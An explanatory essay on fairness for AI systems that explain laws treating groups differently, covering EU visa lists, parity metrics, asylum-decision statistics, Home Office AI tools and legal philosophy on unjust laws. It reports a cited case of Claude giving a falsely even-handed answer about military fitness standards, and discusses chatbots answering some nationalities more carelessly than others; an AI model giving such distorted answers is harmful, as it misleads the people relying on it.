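# Fairness in AI systems that explain laws which treat groups differently

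## Laws that classify people, and AI systems that explain them

Many laws give people different rights according to their nationality, age, sex or immigration status. An AI system that explains one of these laws correctly has to give some people different answers to the same question. An explanation of visa law that gave everyone the same answer, for example, would be false. This makes fairness hard to define, because researchers who study AI bias usually treat a difference between the answers two groups receive as a sign of a problem.

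### One question with several correct answers

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot, "May I enter France for a two-week holiday without a visa?" The answer depends on the traveller's nationality. France applies common European visa rules, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1806* (2018), which sorts countries into two lists. Nationals of countries in Annex I, such as India, Nigeria and China, need a visa to cross the Union's external border. Nationals of countries in Annex II, such as Brazil, Japan and the United States, do not need one for stays of up to 90 days in any 180-day period. EU citizens are on neither list because the regulation covers only people from outside the Union.

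The country on the passport determines the answer in most cases, but the type of passport and the traveller's legal status can change it. Legal status is a standing the law gives a person, such as citizen or refugee, on which other rights depend.

| Traveller | Visa needed for the holiday? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian national | No | Brazil is in Annex II |
| Indian national | Yes | India is in Annex I |
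| Georgian national, ordinary biometric passport | No | Georgia is in Annex II, for biometric passports only |
| Georgian national, diplomatic passport | Yes | A 12-month suspension adopted in March 2026 |
| Recognised refugee living in Germany, German travel document | No | Article 4 exempts refugees who live in a member state and hold its travel document |
| Recognised refugee living in Kenya, Kenyan travel document | Yes | Article 3 looks to the country of residence, and Kenya is in Annex I |
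| Recognised refugee living in Brazil, Brazilian travel document | Depends on France | Article 6 lets each member state decide whether to exempt this group |

Article 1 gives the grounds on which the Union sorts countries into the two lists, including illegal immigration, security, tourism and trade, human rights, and whether the other country admits Europeans without a visa. All of these grounds concern countries rather than the individual traveller, who may be wealthy, law-abiding and certain to go home. Whether it is just to treat people this way is a separate question from what the rule is.

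The two Georgian travellers get different answers because of a recent political dispute. In its *Temporary suspension of the visa exemption for nationals of Georgia* (2026), the European Commission found serious violations of fundamental freedoms by the Georgian authorities and withdrew visa-free entry from holders of diplomatic, service and official passports. It kept the exemption for everyone else to limit the effect on the general population, and the German broadcaster DW confirms that Georgians with standard biometric passports can still enter without a visa for short stays. An official who entered the Union before the suspension began may finish the stay and leave without a visa. If the Commission's concerns persist, it can extend the suspension by 24 months and widen it to all Georgians.

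A correct answer therefore states what the law in force in the relevant place on a stated date provides for the person's situation. An amendment of December 2024 moved Vanuatu from the visa-free list to the visa list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2441* (2025) then revised the procedure for suspending visa-free travel, and the current consolidated text of the visa regulation dates from 30 December 2025.

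AI systems can also make the mistake of treating an announced rule as if it were already in force. The Union plans to make visa-free visitors obtain a €20 online permit called ETIAS before they travel, and travel advice has told them for years to expect it. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the Union had postponed the launch indefinitely. In October, Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) found that the permit still had no launch date and was unlikely to be introduced before the end of the year. A chatbot that tells an American to apply for one today is wrong, though the same advice may be correct in a year.

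### Age, sex and immigration status

A legal classification is a law that makes a right or duty depend on a protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as nationality, age, sex or disability, for which discrimination law generally forbids unequal treatment. Visa lists, which make entry requirements depend on nationality, are one example of a legal classification. Most people live under several such laws without thinking of them as unusual.

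An everyday example is the United Kingdom's state pension age, which is rising from 66 to 67 between 2026 and 2028. Lanyon explains in *The state pension age is about to rise* that for people born between 6 April 1960 and 5 March 1961, the pension age increases in one-month steps depending on date of birth. Selby (2026) shows in *Under age 66 before 6 April this year?* that a person born on 7 April 1960 qualifies one month after turning 66, while a person born on 4 March 1961 qualifies eleven months after. An AI system therefore cannot answer "I am 66, can I claim my pension?" without asking for a date of birth.

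The age of criminal responsibility, which is ten in England and Wales, is a sharper cutoff. A child can be prosecuted for something they did the day after their tenth birthday, but not for the same act the day before it.

Military conscription in the United States is the standard example of a law that treats people differently by sex. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models notice such differences, points out that the compulsory draft applies to men and not to women. Its legal questions reflect US law at the end of 2024. No draft is in operation, but the registration system that would supply one also covers only men.

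Immigration status often decides who can claim welfare benefits. In the United Kingdom, permission to stay can carry a condition known as "no recourse to public funds". People with this condition generally cannot claim universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, while a British citizen with the same rent and wages can. Eligibility can also differ between two foreign nationals with the same passport if one has the condition and the other has settled status, and an AI system that asked only about nationality would miss that difference.

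### How discrimination law leaves room for these rules

Discrimination law's drafters anticipated rules that classify people and allowed for them in several ways.

The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) defines racial discrimination broadly, as treating people differently because of their race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, with the aim or result of impairing their equal enjoyment of human rights. Article 1(2) excludes distinctions that a state makes between citizens and non-citizens. Article 1(3) lets states write their own laws on nationality, citizenship and naturalisation, provided those laws do not discriminate against any particular nationality. A state may therefore reserve something for its own citizens more easily than it may single out, for example, Somalis among the foreigners applying for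 citizenship.

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, the expert body that monitors the convention, has read the exemption for citizenship narrowly. Under its *General recommendation 30 on discrimination against non-citizens* (2005), different treatment based on citizenship or immigration status is discrimination unless the state applies it in pursuit of a legitimate aim and it is proportionate to that aim. The committee accepts that states may allow only citizens to vote and stand for election, and may refuse jobs to non-citizens who lack a work permit. But it says employers must respect the labour rights of such people once they are at work, and it asks states to open public schools to the children of undocumented immigrants.

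The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 4 February 2021* (2021) interpreted the convention more narrowly. Qatar had sued the United Arab Emirates over measures against Qatari nationals, and the court held that "national origin" in the convention does not include current nationality, drawing support from the second and third paragraphs of Article 1. Under the court's interpretation, a rule that classifies people by current nationality does not use a ground the convention covers, whereas under the committee's, the rule can still be discrimination if it is disproportionate. The committee's recommendations do not bind states, and the judgment formally binds only the two parties, so the disagreement remains open in principle, although the court's view carries more weight.

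European Union law uses two other methods. Directive 2000/43, on racial and ethnic equality, does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, rules on the entry and residence of people from outside the Union, or any treatment that follows from their legal status (Article 3(2)). Directive 2000/78, on equality in employment, covers age, but Article 6 allows an age rule that serves a legitimate aim, such as employment policy, by appropriate and necessary means. That test does not apply to state pensions, because the directive excludes payments from state social security schemes.

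The UK Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so a shop that refuses to serve Poles breaks the law. But Schedule 3 exempts ministers and authorised officials from the ban on nationality discrimination when they carry out functions under immigration law. According to Wang and colleagues, US law makes exceptions when an employer can show that a job genuinely requires a certain characteristic, when another government priority such as national security takes precedence, or when a measure remedies past discrimination.

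Several of these exceptions are narrower than they first appear, and this matters for AI systems. Article 1(2) of the convention covers distinctions "made by a State Party". The UK exception protects people who exercise powers under immigration law. Neither provision concerns a private company whose chatbot gives Nigerians careless answers and Canadians careful ones. The lawfulness of a visa rule is therefore no defence for a poor explanation of it. (The exclusion in Directive 2000/43 is wider, since it does not depend on who treats people differently.)

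### Two meanings of "discriminate"

Some of the confusion in this area comes from the word "discriminate", which can mean simply to distinguish between groups or to do so unjustly or out of prejudice. Wang and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophical work, argue that research on fair machine learning often conflates the two meanings and treats any differentiation as unfair.

In their example of what can follow, Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, wrongly replied that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. The reply sounded even-handed, but a woman preparing for a fitness test would be worse off for having read it. A chatbot that tells an Indian traveller to get a visa and a Brazilian traveller that none is needed discriminates in the first sense only. If it gave the Brazilian traveller the current rule and the Indian traveller a rule that lapsed two years ago,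 there would be grounds to suspect discrimination in the second sense as well, even though both received an answer about their own country.

### Explaining the law and deciding a case

An explainer is an AI system that tells people what the law is, or how it applies to them, without deciding their case. Deciders, such as consular staff who refuse a visa or a benefits office that rejects a claim, have to justify treating applicants differently. An explainer reports a difference that a legislature or government has already made. Its typical failures are reporting that difference wrongly, using an outdated version of the law, and leaving out the part that matters to the person asking.

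The separation is useful but incomplete. If a chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she cannot claim a benefit, she may never apply, and so lose the money without an official refusal that she could appeal to a tribunal.

Exact figures on how many people use AI for legal questions are hard to find. Lind (2026), in *The Throughline*, cites a June 2026 Pew Research study in which 42% of Americans said they use chatbots to search for information, but the share of those searches about law is unknown. Exposure to AI may also be higher than this figure because, as Lind notes, search engines such as Google now place AI-written summaries above their results, and many readers may not realise that AI wrote them.

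Lind writes for immigrants in New York, some of whom seek advice on their own cases. She describes how a chatbot can miss facts that users do not know to mention. Someone thinking of applying for asylum may not know that the United States generally rejects applications from people who have been in the country for more than a year, so they may not say when they arrived. A lawyer would usually ask about this in the first interview, but a chatbot works from the facts in the question, so its answer can be accurate about asylum in general and wrong for that person.

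Lawyers and officials also use language models. The UK Home Office, the ministry that rules on asylum claims, gives its caseworkers a chat-based assistant called Asylum Policy Search. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), a caseworker types a question, and the tool finds and summarises the ministry's own notes on conditions and policy for the claimant's country. The caseworker still has to open the full note and cannot decide a claim with the tool alone. A second tool summarises interview transcripts, so it condenses the claimant's evidence rather than explaining the law. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes this tool too as an aid that cannot decide a claim.

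The Home Office tested the search tool between October and December 2024, with 50 caseworkers who used it and 30 who did not. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Of the 39 users who answered a survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the underlying notes accurately and 5% were not. A sample of decisions showed similar quality in both groups, and outcomes for different nationalities were also similar. These results are encouraging about speed but weaker on accuracy, since caseworkers can be confident in a summary that is wrong, and the ministry picked the participating units because they were available.

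The tool has since left the pilot stage. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that all asylum decision-makers have had it since July 2025, that it runs on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and that nobody checks the quality of the text it generates. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so its conclusions should be read with care, but it drew these facts from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information responses. It also found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when caseworkers use AI to summarise country information. An asylum seeker whose caseworker reads a faulty summary cannot ask again or look elsewhere, as a traveller who gets a strange answer about visas can, and whether the error is caught depends on how closely the caseworker reads the full note.

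## Outcome parity: should every group get the same answers?

Outcome parity requires an explainer to give different groups favourable answers, such as "you do not need a visa", equally often. Machine learning researchers call this demographic parity, statistical parity or independence.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, define it for a system that gives each person one of two results. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable answer and A for the person's group. The system satisfies demographic parity if Ŷ is statistically independent of A, which for two groups means:

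Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The formula for outcome parity leaves out what the people in each group are entitled to. An AI system that told every traveller to get a visa would satisfy it, and so would one that answered at random.

Outcome parity is most familiar from hiring. Under a rule of thumb in US guidelines of 1978, a company that hires from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another may be liable for discrimination. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes this rule as parity with some leeway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens from those that provide information, such as search engines, and notes that most of the literature is about allocation. Unlike an employer, which can change its hiring rates by hiring different people,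 a system that explains a law can change its rate of favourable answers only by changing what it tells people about the law, which stays the same.

### What parity costs when entitlements differ

Suppose that 90% of the people in group P and 30% of the people in group Q may enter a country without a visa. The groups might be the residents of two cities, with different mixes of passports. An explainer that makes no mistakes gives the favourable answer to 90% of P and 30% of Q, so it misses parity by 60 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the general point that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it matches the actual outcome. The paper is about predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its argument is stronger for an explainer, because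 the visa rule already exists when the traveller asks about it.

Enforcing parity anyway has a price, and a short calculation gives its minimum. Let p and q be the shares of groups P and Q that are entitled, and let r be the share that receives a favourable answer, which parity makes the same in both groups. An explainer can go wrong in two ways. It can tell people who are not entitled that they are (a false yes), or tell people who are entitled that they are not (a false no). In group P:

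r = p + (share given a false yes) − (share given a false no)

The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least as large as the difference between them, |r − p|. By the same reasoning, the error rate in group Q is at least |r − q|. Therefore:

error rate in P + error rate in Q ≥ |r − p| + |r − q| ≥ |p − q|

The last step holds because the distance from p to r plus the distance from r to q is at least the distance from p to q. Zhao and Gordon proved the resulting bound on the groups' error rates, which applies to every possible algorithm. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the gap or more.

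In the example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 60 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 30% or more. The choice of r determines how the errors are split between the groups.

| Share of each group told "no visa needed" | Lowest possible error rate in P | Lowest possible error rate in Q | Sum | Who gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 70% | 80 points | Everyone who needs a visa, in both groups |
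| 90% | 0% | 60% | 60 points | People in Q who need a visa |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | 60 points | People in P who need no visa, and people in Q who need one |
| 30% | 60% | 0% | 60 points | People in P who need no visa |

A traveller who is wrongly told they can enter without a visa may buy a ticket and lose the money when the airline refuses boarding or a border guard turns them back. Someone who is wrongly told they need a visa either pays and waits for one unnecessarily or stays at home. The first mistake usually comes to light at the airport, but a person who cancels a trip because of the second may never learn that the answer was wrong.

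Overall accuracy can hide the errors that parity causes in a small group. If 9,000 of the explainer's users belong to group P and 1,000 to group Q, giving 90% of each group a favourable answer produces 600 wrong answers. The explainer is then 94% accurate overall, although it has misinformed 60% of group Q. A rate of 30% would produce 5,400 wrong answers, all in group P. A developer who wanted parity with as few errors as possible would therefore choose the 90% rate, and all the errors would fall on the smaller group.

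Relaxing the requirement reduces the number of wrong answers but does not eliminate them. Under the four-fifths rule, an explainer that answered everyone in group P correctly would have to tell at least 72% of group Q that they need no visa, which would be wrong for at least 42% of the group. Adding a requirement of error-rate parity does not help. Under error-rate parity, entitled people have the same risk of a wrong answer in both groups, as do people who are not entitled. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when p and q differ, a system can meet both requirements only if its answers are unrelated to entitlement.

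The bound is highest when group membership alone decides the entitlement. Among Brazilian and Indian nationals who live in their own countries, hold ordinary passports and want a two-week holiday in France, none of the Brazilians needs a visa and all of the Indians do. Parity therefore requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 100 percentage points. An explainer that told everyone to apply for a visa would give both groups the same answer and misinform every Brazilian.

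### Comparing people who are alike in law

A more careful test compares only people who are alike in the respects that matter legally. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, call this conditional statistical parity. They write about courts that detain defendants before trial, and their example is that Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions should face detention at equal rates. Formally:

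E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

Here d(X) is the decision or answer, ℓ(X) stands for the factors that may legitimately affect it, and g(X) is the group. Among people with the same legitimate factors, the expected answer should be the same for every group.

The conditional test helps when a protected attribute only correlates with the legal ground. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two nationalities, S and T, ask whether they can claim universal credit in the United Kingdom. All of them have incomes low enough to qualify, but 100 people in group S and 600 in group T have permission to stay with the "no recourse to public funds" condition, which for simplicity always rules out a claim. Correct answers are then favourable for 90% of group S and 40% of group T, so an explainer that gives them fails outcome parity by 50 points. It passes the conditional test, because everyone without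 the condition is told yes and everyone with it is told no. The test would still detect an explainer that guessed from nationality and wrongly told 100 of the 400 people in group T without the condition that they could not claim. The favourable rate among those 400 would be 75%, against 100% for people in group S without the condition.

The test stops working when the protected attribute is itself the legal ground. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) divides a person's features into protected and legitimate ones, but under a visa list nationality is both. If an auditor counts it as legitimate, the test compares Indians only with other Indians and Brazilians only with other Brazilians. Every explainer then passes, including one that wrongly tells all Brazilians they need a visa and all Indians they don't. (In the formula, ℓ(X) determines g(X), so the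 two sides are equal whatever the answers are.) If the auditor leaves nationality out of the legitimate features, the test becomes outcome parity among people in otherwise similar circumstances, and a correct explainer fails it.

Outcome parity can be a useful test for one attribute but not for another, even under the same law. The UK state pension age, for example, depends on date of birth but not on sex. Comparing the answers given to men and women born on the same day could therefore reveal an error, but comparing the answers given to older and younger people could not, because their pension ages can lawfully differ.

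*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that choosing the legitimate factors gives a decision maker a way to game the test. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) uses the example of a firm that may treat employees differently according to their position, so women are compared with men in the same position. If the firm promotes fewer women, that comparison will not show it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that factors which look legitimate usually correlate to some degree with race and other protected attributes. An explainer is easier to audit than a hiring system, at least where a statute lists the facts that count, because the developer does not choose those facts.

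### When unequal answers are a warning

A large practical advantage of outcome parity is that an auditor can measure it without knowing the correct answers. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, gives this as a reason why outcome parity is widely used. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, asks for an equivalent check when an organisation uses profiling to select people for investigation.

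They also ask users to check whether the groups' underlying rates differ before relying on the measure, and illustrate why with a hypothetical bank. A third of its experienced applicants would repay a mortgage on time, but only a tenth of its young applicants would. In one scenario, the bank satisfies parity by shortlisting 30% of each group. About 22% of the experienced applicants on the shortlist would fail to repay on time, compared with 77% of the young ones.

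The law being explained often shows whether the underlying rates should differ. The UK Equality Act protects Polish and Irish customers equally from a shop that refuses to serve them because of their nationality. Suppose people of both nationalities describe such a refusal to a chatbot in the same words, and it tells 90% of the Irish customers but only 60% of the Polish ones that the shop broke the law. The same share of each group is entitled to that answer, so the error bound is zero and parity requires no loss of accuracy. The gap is evidence of a fault, and an auditor could find the gap by counting the answers each group received. This comparison requires matching descriptions because a neutral law can still give different results to groups whose circumstances differ, as a means-tested benefit does when one group earns less.

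Hertweck and colleagues examine a moral rule that a decision maker should enforce parity if and only if the differences it observes between groups come from measurement error or unjust social disparities. A chatbot that misreads the Polish customers' situation makes something like a measurement error. The part about social disparities is harder to apply to a system that explains the law, since wrongly telling someone yes does not change an unjust law. Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule as a universal one because of two counterexamples, and conclude that the justice of the underlying differences cannot alone determine whether to enforce parity.

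Equal rates are weaker evidence about fairness than unequal ones. A chatbot could tell 80% of the people in each group that they can claim a benefit and still be wrong about which people qualify in one group. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that if the data for two groups differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of such comparisons and still fail another.

Counting is also useful where the law leaves the answer open. Some rules give an official discretion, and others are too new or too vague to be sure how courts will apply them. The auditor then has no known correct answer to check against. A pattern of hopeful answers for one group and discouraging answers for another may be the only visible sign of a problem, though the pattern may also have a lawful explanation.

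### Statistical tests on refugee decisions

Suppose a chatbot tells asylum seekers from one country that they have a good chance of getting asylum, and tells those from another that they have a poor chance. The chatbot might be prejudiced, or it might be describing real differences in the danger they face. Researchers studying human judges' decisions have struggled for years to tell these explanations apart.

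The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Belonging to a persecuted group is therefore part of the legal case for protection. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) argues that a gap between groups is unfair only when legitimate, legally relevant factors cannot explain it. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) likewise rejects equal grant rates across nationalities as a standard, because conditions in the country of origin affect who qualifies.

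Most studies in the United States have instead compared judges who hear similar cases, which is close to conditional parity. The best known, *Refugee Roulette* (2007) by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found grant rates from 9% to 81% among 23 Los Angeles judges who had each decided at least 50 Chinese claims. Raman and colleagues analysed nearly six million immigration court proceedings and compared decisions within the same nationality, court and five-year period. They concluded that the political climate and the individual judge together matter more than the merits of the claim. But their data contain nothing about the merits, so they could not measure how much the merits mattered.

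Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, find the earlier condemnation of the immigration courts largely unsubstantiated. They studied about 92,000 asylum applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in 16 of the busiest courts, and compared each judge only with colleagues sitting on the same day who could have received the same case. They also distinguish differences in grant rates from disagreement about cases, since two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree about every case or about none. Because only one judge decides each case, the data alone are consistent with average agreement anywhere between 63% and 88%. Auerbach and Sobel favour an estimate of 78%.

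Their estimate assumes that evidence missing from the records sways different judges in the same direction, and that it matters as much as the evidence in the records. The study also counts as "not granted" both the roughly 10% of applications that judges denied and the 60% that were withdrawn, abandoned or otherwise closed, so some of the agreement it measures is not about who deserves asylum. High agreement is also to be expected in a court like Atlanta's, where fewer than 2% of applicants succeeded. As Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge, comparing judges with their peers cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Even on their figures, six of the 20 busiest judges in New York differed sharply from their colleagues.

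Research on Canadian decisions found that the choice of statistical method can change the result. Barale and colleagues applied three methods to 59,112 published decisions from 1996 to 2022:

- A count by category found that women succeeded in 20% of cases, minors in 16% and LGBTQIA+ claimants in 12%, against an average of 26%.
- An algorithm that sorted decisions by the similarity of their wording found no significant link with any of these three characteristics.
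- A model trained to predict outcomes gave the claimants' characteristics little weight and relied most on the date of the hearing.

Barale and colleagues also looked at 592 decisions by six judges, three with high grant rates and three who had rejected every claim. LGBTQIA+ claimants did 54 points better before the judges with high grant rates, and minors did 20 points better, but both groups came disproportionately before the other three. *The Judge Variable* (2025) presents these figures as a sign of potential systemic bias in how cases reach judges. The choice of judges accounts for some of the contrast, since any group will look better off elsewhere than before judges who granted nothing. Judges may also specialise, for instance in claims from certain countries, which could produce uneven caseloads without bias. A researcher would need to examine the judges' reasons to tell these explanations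 apart, and none of the three methods captured those reasons.

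## When a different answer is legitimate

Counting answers cannot show whether a gap between two groups is legitimate. That depends on which people an explainer ought to treat alike. The usual argument for allowing different answers is short:

1. Fairness requires treating like cases alike.
2. When a person asks what the law is, the law determines which cases are alike.
3. An explainer that gives groups different answers, all of them correct, therefore treats them fairly.

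The argument works well for the visa chatbot, but it is less convincing when a legislature has distinguished between groups unjustly, because a system that explains the law then adopts that distinction along with the rest of it.

### The like-cases formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces the formula "treat like cases as like" to Aristotle, who also distinguished two kinds of equality. Numerical equality gives everyone the same amount. Proportional equality gives people what they are due. If one person has the relevant quality in amount X and another has it in amount Y, their shares X′ and Y′ should satisfy:

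X / Y = X′ / Y′

Someone who works twice as many hours as a colleague in the same job should get twice the pay, which is proportional rather than numerical equality. Answers about the law are rarely amounts, but the distinction is still useful. Outcome parity requires numerical equality between groups, whereas a correct explainer gives each person the answer that fits their situation.

The formula does not specify which quality is relevant. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the dominant view of equality from Plato and Aristotle until Rousseau, and notes that it allowed unequal treatment of anyone who did not count as an equal.

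Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the formula into a mathematical condition, now known as individual fairness. Their main example was a company that decides which credit card offers to show to visitors to its website. The method needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 if they are alike for the task to 1 if they are completely unlike. The system M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if, for every pair of people:

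D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D measures how far apart the two distributions are. With only two possible answers, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of getting a given answer.

The condition fits language models because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose two Brazilians with identical circumstances ask about a holiday in France, so the distance between them is 0. One writes fluent English, and a chatbot has a 95% chance of telling them that they don't need a visa. The other makes spelling mistakes, and the chance falls to 70%. The difference of 0.25 is greater than the distance of 0, so the chatbot is unfair. A Brazilian and an Indian are at distance 1 for this question, so the condition lets their answers differ completely.

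More generally, let the distance between two people be 0 when the law gives them the same answer and 1 when it doesn't. An explainer that is always correct then always satisfies the condition, but a wrong one can satisfy it too. Dwork and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy it by treating everyone identically, so a chatbot that told every traveller to get a visa would also pass. The condition never requires different answers for different people, so an auditor has to check separately that the answers differ where the law does.

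Dwork and colleagues also showed that individual fairness guarantees outcome parity only if the two groups are close together. They measured this by the "earthmover distance", the least average distance people would have to move to turn one group's mix into the other's. In the earlier example, 90% of group P and 30% of group Q could travel without a visa. The groups are therefore 0.6 apart under the legal distance, and a correct explainer misses parity by the same 60 points.

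Choosing the distance is the hard part. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that the people who set the policy have to define it, and that similarity can mean different things in different contexts. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. An explainer can take the distance from the statute, but the mathematics works equally well with an unjust distance, such as one taken from a racist statute.

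### Is equality an empty idea?

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the like-cases formula has no content of its own. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982) sets out the reasoning. No two people are alike in every respect, so the formula would never apply if it required that. If being alike in any respect were enough, it would require the same treatment for everyone, because any two people have something in common. "Alike" must therefore mean alike according to some rule about how to treat people. Once we have that rule, we can apply it directly, and the comparison adds nothing.

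If Westen is right, explaining the law fairly just means explaining it correctly. When a chatbot wrongly tells a Brazilian that they need a visa, we can tell that the answer is false without knowing what the chatbot told Indians.

Burton replies that rules are empty in the same way. The US Constitution forbids laws that abridge "the freedom of speech", but a judge cannot tell from those words alone whether a person may hang the governor in effigy. To apply the rule, the judge must first decide whether doing so is more like criticising the governor in a speech or more like hanging the actual governor. Burton concludes that the argument for abolishing equality must be flawed, because it would abolish legal rules as well.

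Both have a point, depending on the law. A visa list consists of country names, so there is little to compare. But to say whether a landlord's conduct amounts to harassment, an explainer must decide which earlier cases the conduct resembles, and it might do this more generously for some tenants than for others.

Westen's argument also leaves out how errors are distributed. If a chatbot misinforms 100 of its 1,000 users, it matters whether all 100 are Nigerian. Westen could reply that this concern rests on another right, such as a right to an equal chance of a correct answer. He accepted that some rights involve factual comparisons. But the comparison is central to this right, since an auditor cannot tell whether the chatbot respects it without comparing Nigerian users with other users.

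### When the law is unjust

In 1950, an ordinance in Montgomery, Alabama, required bus companies to seat Black and white passengers separately. If passengers then could have asked a chatbot where they could sit, the correct answer would have depended on their race. The argument from like cases implies that a chatbot giving that answer would have treated them fairly, but most people today would hesitate to say so.

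Nationality law provides current examples. The annual survey by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), *Background Note on Gender Equality, Nationality Laws and Statelessness 2026* (2026), lists 24 countries where mothers who are citizens from birth do not have the same right as fathers to pass their nationality to their biological children. The total is 28 when naturalised mothers and adopted children are included.

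Lebanon is one of the 24. A Lebanese father can pass on his nationality in all situations, although he must legally recognise a child born outside marriage. A Lebanese mother can do so only if the child is born outside marriage and she is the first to recognise it. Suppose a Lebanese brother and sister, each married to a foreigner, ask a chatbot whether their newborn children are Lebanese. The correct answers are yes for him and no for her. If her husband is stateless, her child may have no nationality.

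In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) accepts that any system of general rules contains the principle of treating like cases alike, and that the rules themselves supply the criteria of likeness. But he calls this justice in the administration of the law, which he separates from the justice of the law itself. A legal system could apply "hideously oppressive" laws with "the most pedantic impartiality", including laws that left a slave population without protection from violence.

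A chatbot that answers the brother and sister correctly is fair only in the way an impartial official is fair. That doesn't mean Lebanon treats them fairly, since they are alike in every respect that ought to matter. The correct answer is still more useful to the sister. If the chatbot told her that her child was Lebanese, the registry would turn her away, and she might lose time she needed to secure another nationality.

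A more radical objection is that a sufficiently unjust statute is not law. The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch came to this view after seeing how readily his country's lawyers had served the Nazi regime. If he was right, a chatbot that reported such a statute as law would be wrong, and the second premise would need an exception for extreme injustice.

Hart tests the idea on the case of a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband and reported him in 1944 for insulting Hitler. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In Hart's account, a West German court convicted her in 1949 of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, on the ground that the Nazi statute offended the conscience of decent people. Hart later accepted that the report he relied on had misdescribed the court's reasoning, so the case is best read as a hypothetical. He thought it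 would have been more honest to leave her unpunished or to pass an openly retrospective law, because the court's approach hid that punishing her meant giving up an important principle.

Hart preferred to say that some "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed". Everyone can understand that criticism, whereas many people reject the claim that an evil statute isn't law. His position also suits an AI system that explains laws, because someone deciding whether to break an unjust law needs to know what the police and the courts are likely to do. A passenger in Montgomery who heard only that the ordinance was not really law could have been arrested for acting on the advice.

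### Stating a rule without endorsing it

An explainer that tells the sister "your child is not Lebanese" may seem to approve of the rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a kind of statement that avoids this. He called it a detached statement, and it says what someone ought to do from a point of view the speaker does not share. McBride discusses two of his examples in *Detached Statements* (2017). In one, an Orthodox Jew asks a Catholic friend, an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do. In the other, a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. A rabbi or a fellow vegetarian could use the same words to make a committed statement.

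McBride's analysis turns on the position of the word "ought". One could read the Catholic's advice in two ways:

- If you intend to follow rabbinical law, you ought to do this.
- You ought to make sure that, if you intend to follow rabbinical law, you do this.

McBride rejects the first reading because it would let people create obligations simply by forming intentions. Under the second reading, the friend can either do what rabbinical law requires or stop intending to follow it. Detached advice therefore doesn't settle whether the friend should comply. Similarly, a chatbot can tell a passenger what the bus ordinance requires without telling them they ought to obey it.

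Raz's examples work because both the speaker and the listener know that the speaker does not share the point of view being described, but a chatbot's users may not know this about the chatbot. "No, nationality comes from the father" sounds like a fact about families, while "under Lebanon's nationality law, a married mother cannot pass on her nationality" is clearly a report of a rule. The second version also names the country, which makes the answer easier to check.

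Explaining the reasons for a law requires the same care. If a user asks why a country restricts mothers in this way and the chatbot replies that the rule protects national unity, it has adopted the government's justification. It could instead attribute that reason to the government and say whether others dispute it.

### When a true explanation demeans or assists

Detachment does not remove every objection, because true statements can insult people. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman notes that we constantly distinguish between people. For example, a state refuses to license drivers under 16, and a company avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. She argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them, and that the common explanations, such as prejudice, stereotypes and departures from merit, do not account for our judgments about such cases. On her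 account, whether an act demeans someone depends on its meaning, so a developer could not defend a demeaning chatbot by showing that nobody intended to insult anyone.

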